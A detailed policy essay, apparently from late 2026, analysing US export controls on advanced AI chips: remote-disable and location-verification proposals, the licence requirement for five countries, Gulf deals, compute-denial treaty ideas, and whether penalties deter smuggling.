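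The text also does not direct Commerce to require "geofencing", which would make a chip stop working outside an approved area, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This falls short of a ban because the same clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Commerce might still try to make an off switch a condition of an individual export licence.

The requirement would apply when somebody exported, reexported or transferred a chip. H100s that stayed with the same user in Malaysia would be unaffected, although Commerce could verify where they were and record who used them. An exporter that broke the requirement would face the usual fines or prosecution under the Export Control Reform Act.

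In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, makes two good criticisms of the bill's March version that also apply to the June one. Inspections only have to be "periodic", so an operator with advance notice could bring in borrowed chips or hide a problem. The deadlines are also long. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the main requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms as late as about the end of 2030.

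The text also became weaker between March and June. The March version required the final rule to include reports to BIS when a check failed, while the June version only allows such reports. The June version also makes the requirement depend on what Commerce recommends in its own study, and lets Commerce waive the requirement if it would overburden American chip companies and certain other conditions are met.

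The bill gained an important supporter on 3 December 2026, when Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the package of chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee released the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House, 2026). This defence bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) and takes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026).

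Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) describes the December requirement as a security mechanism for verifying diversion. This fits the June text and does not suggest a duty to disable chips, though the details may have changed in negotiations. As of 9 December, the House could vote on the bill within days, but the Senate also had to pass it and the president had to sign it before it became law.

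### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

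Foster co-sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which has not publicly confirmed his account. The account is still plausible, because Nvidia's software can already indicate a chip's country and its recent data-centre chips contain keys that customers use to check that the hardware is genuine. It is less certain that the system would withstand a well-funded smuggler, and nobody seems to have tested this at scale.

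### Security and trust

The case for disabling chips is that revoking permission is a weak penalty if the buyer can keep using everything it has received. Megaspeed went on the Entity List and kept all its chips. If those chips had needed a new licence every 90 days to run, BIS could have told the issuer to stop renewing the licences, and the chips would have stopped working within about three months without a raid or help from a foreign court.

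Nvidia strongly opposes making chips that can be disabled after delivery. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access). He argued that such features would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to decrypt messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year, and it was never widely adopted.

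Security is a good reason to oppose an off switch. Anyone who stole the signing key could shut down every chip that accepts commands signed with it, perhaps including chips in hospitals and power companies. Customers already depend on Nvidia to protect the key that signs its chips' firmware, as supporters of an off switch can point out. But customers can test a firmware update before installing it, while an off switch is useful only if they cannot refuse the command.

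With expiring licences, a thief who stole the issuer's key could keep smuggled chips running but could not shut down anyone else's, provided that the chips accepted no other commands. An attacker could still shut down customers' chips by knocking out the renewal service until their licences expired. The issuer could split its key among several organisations so that one stolen part would be useless, and give customers spare licences for emergencies.

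The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* applies the security objection to location verification as well. Any additional software can have flaws, and spies would be interested in a list of where thousands of AI chips are. But a system that only answers a location check doesn't need to be able to stop the chip, so the danger is much smaller. The June text also does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

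Wrongful shutdown is harder to solve with engineering. Officials could rely on a mistaken name match, or the government could change its policy, as it did with the H20. If the issuer refused to renew the licences, a company that owned its chips would be as helpless as Nayara was when Microsoft suspended its services. Written notice, a quick appeal and slowing the chips before stopping them would help, but these measures would probably reassure a German manufacturer more than a foreign government that expected to quarrel with Washington.

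On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip. It cited American proposals for tracking chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied there was one. The accusation also suited Beijing because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But if a law required off switches, a future accusation of this kind would be true. China has continued to object to the American proposals, and in July 2026 it denounced the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two related measures into the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

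Customers may have few alternatives to American AI chips for now. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, quotes former official Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, many buyers would accept some loss of control to get American chips, though doing so would also give them a stronger reason to help a rival chipmaker catch up.

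Expiring licences therefore make more sense as an option for risky sales than as a requirement for every chip. BIS could offer them to a Malaysian reseller whose application it would otherwise refuse, with the renewal terms and the right of appeal in the contract. The reseller could then decide whether the chips were worth the risk. Ordinary buyers in Germany or Japan would need only a location check. Chinese companies are the least likely to take such an offer, because Beijing would probably tell them not to.

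## Penalties against countries

The measures described so far target companies or the chips they hold, but the United States can also restrict the country where the chips are. This puts pressure on the host government, which has the customs officers and police that BIS lacks abroad. In the November 2026 remote-access rule, BIS imposed a licence requirement on five countries and threatened harsher measures against any country that tolerates evasion. Researchers have also proposed treaties under which a country could lose compute for building dangerous AI.

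### What the United States threatens

In the rule, BIS committed to monitoring "countries that tolerate evasion" and to considering "a range of consequences" for them. It gave four examples: import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, a lower standing in the export control system, and blacklisting of the foreign parties involved.

BIS did not explain what it means to tolerate evasion. A government whose officials take bribes from smugglers clearly tolerates it. It is less clear whether a government does if its police investigate but find too little evidence to charge anyone, as happened in Singapore with Megaspeed's former chief executive. The threat also doesn't specify a standard of proof, a warning period or a way for the government to reply.

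BIS regulates exports, so other parts of the US government would have to impose any import restrictions. The president can limit imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security, and the US Trade Representative can retaliate against unfair foreign practices. Both routes normally begin with an investigation. The president could block imports faster by declaring an emergency, although the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency powers law does not authorise tariffs. Import restrictions could also harm businesses well outside the data centre industry. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, or more than $50 billion, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), and much of it comes from factories that have had no part in server smuggling.

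A new licence requirement would be much quicker. The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the existing five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

A country's standing in the export control system depends on its Country Groups. Companies in Group B, for example, can receive some low-value shipments without a licence. A country that BIS moved into group D:1 or D:4, which cover national security and missile technology concerns, could lose such privileges for many goods besides chips. It could also face a licence requirement for AI chips, which the November rule restored for both groups, as Morrison Foerster explain. Group D:5 would be far worse, because BIS would treat every company headquartered there like a Chinese one, even if the company's data centre was in Japan. But D:5 follows American arms embargoes, so a country is unlikely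 to be moved there over chips alone.

Blacklisting is the most selective of the four penalties. It could be an Entity List entry or a "temporary export prohibition", which seems similar to a temporary denial order. The EAR's definition of a "person" includes government agencies, and BIS put Chinese police bureaus on the Entity List in 2019. BIS could therefore list a port authority that helped smugglers without restricting the whole country.

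### The licence requirement for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. The table shows how this would work for 1,000 H100s going to a data centre in Johor.

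| Buyer | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An American cloud provider with no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| An American cloud provider that plans to rent all the chips to a Beijing company | Yes, under section 744.24, the remote-access control |
| A Malaysian telephone company | Yes |
| A German carmaker's Malaysian subsidiary | Yes |

BIS reviews these applications case by case. It justified the requirement by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and did not accuse any of the five governments of breaking a promise. The requirement still works much like a penalty because honest buyers must wait for permission they did not previously need.

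Brazil is an unusual case. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule gives no reason for including Brazil, and suggests that the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans to use a large data centre. If so, the result is slightly strange, because recommending videos is exempt from the remote-access control but apparently not from the country-wide requirement.

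Suppliers may have gone further than the rule. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that Dell and Supermicro told customers in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia was not allowing their server orders to ship. The Financial Times report appeared by 26 November, but Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) dates the halt to 29 November. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. While it lasts, even a Malaysian company with a valid licence might not receive its servers.

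### How the five governments responded

Singapore offered help without accepting a duty to enforce American law. Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government could facilitate American checks on local companies and would act against businesses that used Singapore to get around other countries' controls. Wong also said that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Sales figures alone are therefore poor evidence of smuggling through Singapore.

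In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines, in a case involving servers worth about $390 million. Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore even if breaking an American licensing rule is not. A separate investigation looked at possible false declarations by Megaspeed and Alice Huang over server purchases. It ended with a stern warning and a ban on returning to Singapore for Huang, who had knowingly given the police inaccurate information.

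Malaysia has gone furthest in writing its own rules. Since July 2025, it has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice from anyone who exports or transships high-performance American AI chips or sends them through the country. Smugglers will not apply for permits, but Malaysian officers can investigate them for moving chips without one, which is an offence under local law. The requirement does not apply to a company that keeps the chips in Johor and rents them to customers in Beijing.

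After the November rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Alhadjri and Zain report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026) that the government also began to review past chip shipments with help from customs. The government told the operators of 117 approved data centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven companies that BIS had blacklisted, including Megaspeed International.

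Johari complained that Malaysia could not enforce the rules without knowing who imported the chips, and asked Washington to "give us a list". The request is reasonable, since BIS will learn about most new buyers from licence applications and exporters' reports. American law generally keeps licensing information confidential, but the Commerce Department can release it when that serves the national interest.

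Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, but rejected similar limits on Chinese and other investors. The November rule instead restricts chips coming into Malaysian data centres, so Anwar may have been describing separate trade talks. His position also conflicts less with the rule than it seems to, because a Chinese company can still invest in a Malaysian chip factory under the rule, though it may not be able to obtain American AI chips for a data centre there.

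Indonesia promised to coordinate its ministries, enforce its existing rules and talk to Washington. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, urged data centres to check their customers and their customers' workloads. Hafid also said most AI services the public uses, including recommender systems, fall outside the rule. That is probably true of the remote-access control, but an Indonesian company would still need a licence to import the chips that run those services.

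Thailand's Board of Investment expected little effect because the country's main digital investors are American, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). The commerce minister was more cautious. An earlier bangkokbiznews report, from 18 November, gives the American share of Thai chip imports as 0.7 per cent in one place and puts the affected imports at 6 to 7 per cent in another. Neither figure is a good measure of the effect on Thailand, because an Nvidia server shipped from Taiwan also needs a licence but would not count as an import from the United States.

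On 17 November, Brazil's government was still assessing the effects of the US restriction on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated access instead of having new conditions imposed on them. Exporters had needed licences to send them advanced chips since 2023 because both countries are in group D:4.

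In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. According to the Commerce Department, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with Washington in November 2025. The White House said it would give the kingdom American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence.

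That month the Commerce Department authorised exports to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Each chip has a TPP of at least 40,000, so each company's allowance is at least 1.4 billion TPP, over 100 times the threshold in the remote-access rule. BIS went further in July 2026, when it gave the Emirati government and certain companies a licence exemption.

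The governments have published announcements and fact sheets, but apparently not the full security terms. None of the public texts seems to name a penalty for a breach. Washington could still refuse further licences, withdraw the UAE's exemption or blacklist a company. Doing so could put at risk the investment pledged to the United States, which is $1.4 trillion over ten years from the UAE and almost $1 trillion from Saudi Arabia.

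A private contract was more specific about who would hear a dispute. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies agreed on security commitments, and Reuters reported that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke them. Damages would not recover a diverted chip.

### Treaties that would take compute away

*Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a club of countries that would regulate their most powerful AI systems, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting that regulation. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could offer hardware to countries that cooperate and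 withhold it from those that don't.

O'Keefe's proposal is a sketch that leaves open who would decide that a member had broken the rules, how many warnings the member would get and how it could regain access. If the chip-producing countries made those decisions alone, the others might see little difference from the current American controls.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published a much more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Members would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach the training limit, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

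A technical body would inspect sites and collect evidence, and members could ask one another to explain suspicious activity. Outside emergencies, members would first try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", such as seizing chips, sabotaging a project through cyberattacks or destroying hardware by military force. The technical body would review these actions, but a member would not have to wait for its approval. A member could therefore respond quickly, but it could also start a war over evidence that other governments find unconvincing.

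### A violator with its own chips

Cutting off exports works best against a country that cannot make its own chips. Suppose a country has a million H100-class chips, imports 400,000 a year and makes another 100,000 a year. If the imports stop, it will have 1.3 million chips after three years instead of 2.5 million, ignoring failures. The country keeps the chips it already has, but ends up with about half the compute it would have had.

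China is the obvious example of a country that makes its own AI chips, since Huawei designs them and Chinese foundries manufacture them. O'Keefe's club could slow that production by withholding chipmaking machines, spare parts and advanced memory. Under the institute's draft, inspectors would instead monitor chip factories so that new chips went straight to registered sites. If the violator expelled the inspectors, it would keep the factories and the chips, and the other members would have to choose between sanctions and force.

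The United States and China, which would have to lead such a treaty, have not agreed on anything close to it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but neither government has published a penalty for violating them.

### The Iran snapback

The United Nations has already used a penalty that takes effect unless governments vote to stop it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran but allowed them to "snap back" in three steps:

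1. A country still in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return.

Russia could normally veto new sanctions, but under this process a veto could only help to restore the old ones. France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China rejected the process as invalid.

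| Arrangement | Who judges a breach | What happens to a country with its own supply |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | The US government | It loses American chips but keeps making its own |
| Gulf agreements | Not public; in practice the US government | Neither country makes advanced AI chips |
| *Chips for Peace* | Left open | Members could withhold chipmaking equipment |
| The institute's draft treaty | Inspectors report, but any member can act | Sanctions first, then possibly sabotage or force |
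| Iran snapback | Any country still in the deal, unless the Council overrules it | Iran kept its enriched uranium and its expertise |

A snapback for compute could be easier to enforce than the one for Iran. Russia can trade with Iran regardless of what the Security Council decides, but it does not make advanced chips and so cannot supply them to another country. Enforcement would depend mostly on the few countries that produce the chips.

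Thirty days would be too long, though, because 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in that time. An automatic penalty also gives a lot of power to the accuser, who might be pursuing an unrelated quarrel. A better design might stop new shipments as soon as a member makes a documented accusation, and restore them after 30 days unless inspectors find a breach. A false accusation would then stop an innocent country's deliveries for a month rather than for years.

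### Objections

Country-wide controls punish companies that have done nothing wrong. They may also distort competition. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that the exemption could give American cloud firms an advantage in Thailand. Supporters can reply that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that blacklisting companies one at a time fails when a smuggler can register a new one within days. These are good reasons to check buyers but weaker reasons to exempt some by nationality, since several defendants in the smuggling cases ran American companies. BIS could offer the same exemption to any operator that accepts inspections and reports its customers, whatever its nationality.

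The sovereignty objection is that Washington is making other governments police its rules. No country has a right to American technology, so the United States can reasonably attach conditions to its sale. That reply is less convincing when the chip is made in Taiwan, and weaker still if Washington restricts imports of unrelated goods. Singapore's position seems a workable compromise. It enforces its own laws against fraud and false declarations, and lets American officials check how companies use the chips.

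Pressure could also push countries towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the statement a day later. For now, Huawei's chips are weaker than American ones and in short supply, and BIS has warned that using some of them may violate American law. But a company that only wants to run a chatbot does not need the best chip, and Chinese factories will probably make more chips each year.

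The risk is greater if a country does not know how to get the restrictions lifted. BIS does not appear to have published what Malaysia must do to get off the five-country list. BIS could ask for a register of large chip clusters, regular inspections and prompt investigation of suspected smuggling, and promise to lift the requirement after a year of compliance. Malaysia would then have a reason to spend money on enforcement instead of looking for another supplier.

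## Whether the threat of losing compute deters

A smuggler, a large cloud company and the government of Malaysia would all react differently to the threat of losing American chips. The argument that the threat prevents breaches has five premises:

1. The authorities detect breaches often enough.
2. Violators lose more than they gain.
3. The government is willing to punish them.
4. Violators cannot replace the compute they lose.
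5. Buyers who keep their commitments keep their access.

A very large penalty can deter violations even when detection is unlikely, but it does not deter anyone who expects the government not to impose it.

### What a breach has to cost

The economist Gary Becker explained how detection and punishment work together in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In his model, people compare what they would gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by their chance of receiving it. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average result, obeys the rule if:

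chance of punishment × total loss > gain

Suppose a firm can make $20 million by diverting servers and has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and punished. To deter the firm, its total loss from punishment, including fines, confiscated profits and lost business, must exceed $200 million ($20 million ÷ 0.10). At a 25 per cent chance, a loss of just over $80 million would be enough.

Smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China by the research group Epoch AI. At a markup of 50 per cent, the firm would have to divert $40 million of servers to gain $20 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the transaction value, or $80 million, so the fine alone deters the firm only if the chance of punishment is above 25 per cent.

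Markups vary widely between real deals. Epoch AI lists one $180 million order that reportedly resold for $230 million. The maximum fine would outweigh that markup if the chance of punishment were above 14 per cent. For another order, whose price rose from about $50 million to $103 million on resale, the chance would have to be above 53 per cent. These calculations leave out the smuggler's costs and the risk of prison, but they also assume that BIS imposes the maximum fine and collects it.

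Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement, considers the present limits on fines too low and told Congress that arms export law allows about $1.2 million per violation. Raising the fixed sum for export violations to that level would not change the maximum fine for a $40 million shipment, because the law already allows a fine of twice the shipment's value, or $80 million. Raising the multiple from two to five would increase the maximum to $200 million.

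The threat of losing all future supply could deter a large cloud company. Suppose the company would lose $300 million a year in profit if it could not buy new chips, and a blacklisting would last three years. It would risk $900 million to gain $20 million by breaking its commitments, so even a 3 per cent chance of punishment should deter it.

A shell company that its owners plan to abandon after one shipment has no future business to lose. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that setting one up online costs a few thousand dollars. A 10 per cent chance of blacklisting therefore costs the owners a few hundred dollars on average. Seizing the servers would cost them more, but a 10 per cent chance of losing a $40 million shipment is still an average loss of only $4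 million.

Prison can deter a company's owners because they cannot escape it by abandoning the company. An American reseller might give up $20 million to avoid even a small chance of several years in prison, but a broker in Shenzhen is largely beyond the reach of American prosecutors.

Large companies can also be tempted if the breach is big enough. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the gap does not prove that it diverted any chips. If a cloud provider diverted 50,000 chips worth $1.7 billion and sold them at a 50 per cent markup, it would gain $850 million. With a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the provider would have to stand to lose more than $8.5 billion to be deterred, which is probably more than all the future business of a mid-sized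 provider is worth.

### How many chips get through

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes. In the first, 38 to 150 small sellers buy chips through shell companies, and each moves between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. For example, 75 sellers each moving 130 chips a month would supply 117,000 a year. In the second, between one and ten real cloud companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert at least 40 per cent of them.

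They gave a 75 per cent chance to the first route operating alone, 20 per cent to both operating, and about 5 per cent to the framework being wrong. They produced the estimate by drawing randomly from these ranges. They acknowledge that they concentrated on ways smuggling could succeed, so the model probably understates the difficulties. In October 2023, they had forecast even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

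Later estimates often count chips in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed relative to an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this measure ignores memory and software.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| An analyst at ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
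| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated how much AI compute had been smuggled into China by combining two calculations. One started from alleged diversions, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other estimated sales by dealers in China. If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

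The three estimates are less independent than they look. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model for its dealer estimate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cited a figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which may be ChinaTalk's estimate with the units changed.

Trade records provide a better check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers could have caused this gap by hiding servers from Malaysian customs but declaring them in China, where selling the chips is legal. At about $31,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 100,000 chips. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons,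 and not all servers contain AI chips.

### How often smugglers get caught

Nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect. Epoch AI assumes a rate between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This rate also includes cases that journalists uncovered, many of which lead to no penalty. The two guilty pleas in the American cases, from Alan Hao Hsu and his company, cover 1,776 H100s by Epoch AI's count, or about 0.3 per cent of its median estimate of all smuggling. Most of the other prosecutions are still under way, however.

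BIS has few people to improve these odds. Its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The enforcement unit had 299 positions, and the administration wanted 669. A year earlier, BIS (2025) had reported that its agents were each handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads.

Staffing is especially thin abroad. BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In July 2026, Kessler said 25 enforcement officials were overseas and asked for 65. Grunewald and Fist found that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

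BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after delivery. Officers abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 officers all year. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, not just AI chips. They can miss a well-prepared smuggler. In a case Grunewald and Fist describe, a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to show inspectors 2,400 H100s, and the chips left for China some weeks later.

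But BIS doesn't have to catch each shipment as it happens, because one informant or seized computer can expose years of sales. A large scheme also needs many people to keep quiet, and Grunewald and Fist propose paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. On an $80 million fine, that would be $8 million to $24 million, so most warehouse staff could probably earn more by reporting a smuggler than by working for one. BIS's enforcement budget is also growing, from $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to $122 million in 2026, with $301 million requested for 2027.

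### Whether Washington will act

Detection deters only if punishment is likely to follow. If the authorities detect a quarter of breaches and punish 40 per cent of those they detect, a breach has only a 10 per cent chance of being punished.

The Megaspeed case suggests that the chance of being penalized can be low. BIS blacklisted the company 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. When Treasury Secretary Bessent pressed Commerce Secretary Lutnick to act, Lutnick did not immediately commit to anything, according to a CNN report relayed in *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026). Former Commerce officials have also alleged that the department failed to act on other evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

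The government has reportedly held back partly because it is concerned about upsetting China. EconoTimes' *Bessent challenges Lutnick over delays in Mega Speed export curbs* (2026) places the Megaspeed dispute amid divisions over China policy. The evidence is more direct for other companies. In June, Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reported that the government had held off blacklisting the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing. An interagency committee had approved the listings in 2025, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), which cites Reuters.

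Holding back a penalty can make sense in a negotiation, but it makes a company's risk depend partly on how the trade talks are going. A smuggler may then decide to expand in a year when penalties seem less likely. The Megaspeed delay is weaker evidence than the 100 suspended listings, because prosecutors may have had good reasons to ask for a pause.

BIS has been more willing to punish companies that American law can easily reach. According to its annual report, civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. This is probably the eighteen-fold increase that the Commerce and Justice Departments claimed in November 2026, and it is measured from a quiet year. Still, the Applied Materials settlement shows that BIS will impose the maximum penalty on a large American company.

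Blacklisting also seems to harm companies more than it used to. According to the annual report, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences to supply companies on the Entity List, mostly SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, BIS granted only 16 new ones.

The think tank FDD argued in June 2026 that when Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left American firms unsure for a year whether they needed licences to sell chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Trump officials disputed that there had been any gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

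The officials are right about the law, because the 2023 licence requirement still applied. But a company that thinks a rule has lapsed has no reason to fear breaking it, so FDD is right about deterrence. BIS weakened the threat further by granting relief for chips already delivered.

### Whether Chinese chips are a substitute

Losing American chips is a smaller threat to a company that can buy Chinese ones. Chinese manufacturers supplied 41 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 per cent from about 95 per cent in 2022 (Mills 2026, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*). China provided 9 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, and by May 2026 Nvidia's forecast for the quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

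The smuggling estimates suggest that these substitutes are far from perfect. Buyers would be unlikely to pay large markups for illegal Nvidia chips if they could easily use Huawei's instead. FDD cites a New York Times report that China's armed forces kept seeking Nvidia chips even as they used more Huawei processors. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable AI models developed solely in China by 2025 used Chinese chips for training.

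Supply has also been a problem. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In April 2025 the think tank IFP estimated that the better version of the chip had about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running trained models. At that rate, 400,000 chips would do the work of about 240,000 H100s, half of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China that year. Huawei also evaded export controls to get some of its supply, using shell companies to obtain over two million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) from TSMC.

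The threat of losing compute is stronger against a company that trains frontier models than against one that runs a chatbot. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's chips often have defects and that the supply is spread across many developers, which makes large training runs harder. A chatbot needs fewer chips working together, and its owner can add weaker chips as demand grows.

### Whether keeping the rules pays

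The incentive to comply depends on how much more likely an honest company is to keep its supply than a dishonest one. If an honest company has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its supply and a dishonest one has a 70 per cent chance, the expected loss from cheating is only a tenth of the supply's value.

Recent American policy has narrowed this difference. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November 2026 rule made buyers in five countries apply for licences regardless of their own record. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. If that is correct, the government is making honest buyers wait while failing to screen out suspicious ones. The Gulf agreements are a better model because they offer access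 in return for security, though outsiders cannot check the terms.

Critics also argue that frequent withdrawals drive buyers to other suppliers. The fall in Nvidia's Chinese market share fits this claim, but it does not show that unpredictability was the cause. The United States had restricted the best chips since 2022, and Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese ones. A steady, predictable ban might have had a similar effect.

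There is little evidence so far of a similar shift outside China. A buyer in Malaysia or the UAE can usually keep its American chips even if it loses permission to buy more, so it makes sense to buy them while it can. But it may also start testing Chinese chips and rewriting its software to run on them. Once it has done that work, a second cut-off would harm it much less than the first, and the United States would have less influence over it. Mandatory off switches would speed up the move to Chinese chips, because the buyer could no longer count on its American chips continuing to work.

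### Breaches that never happened

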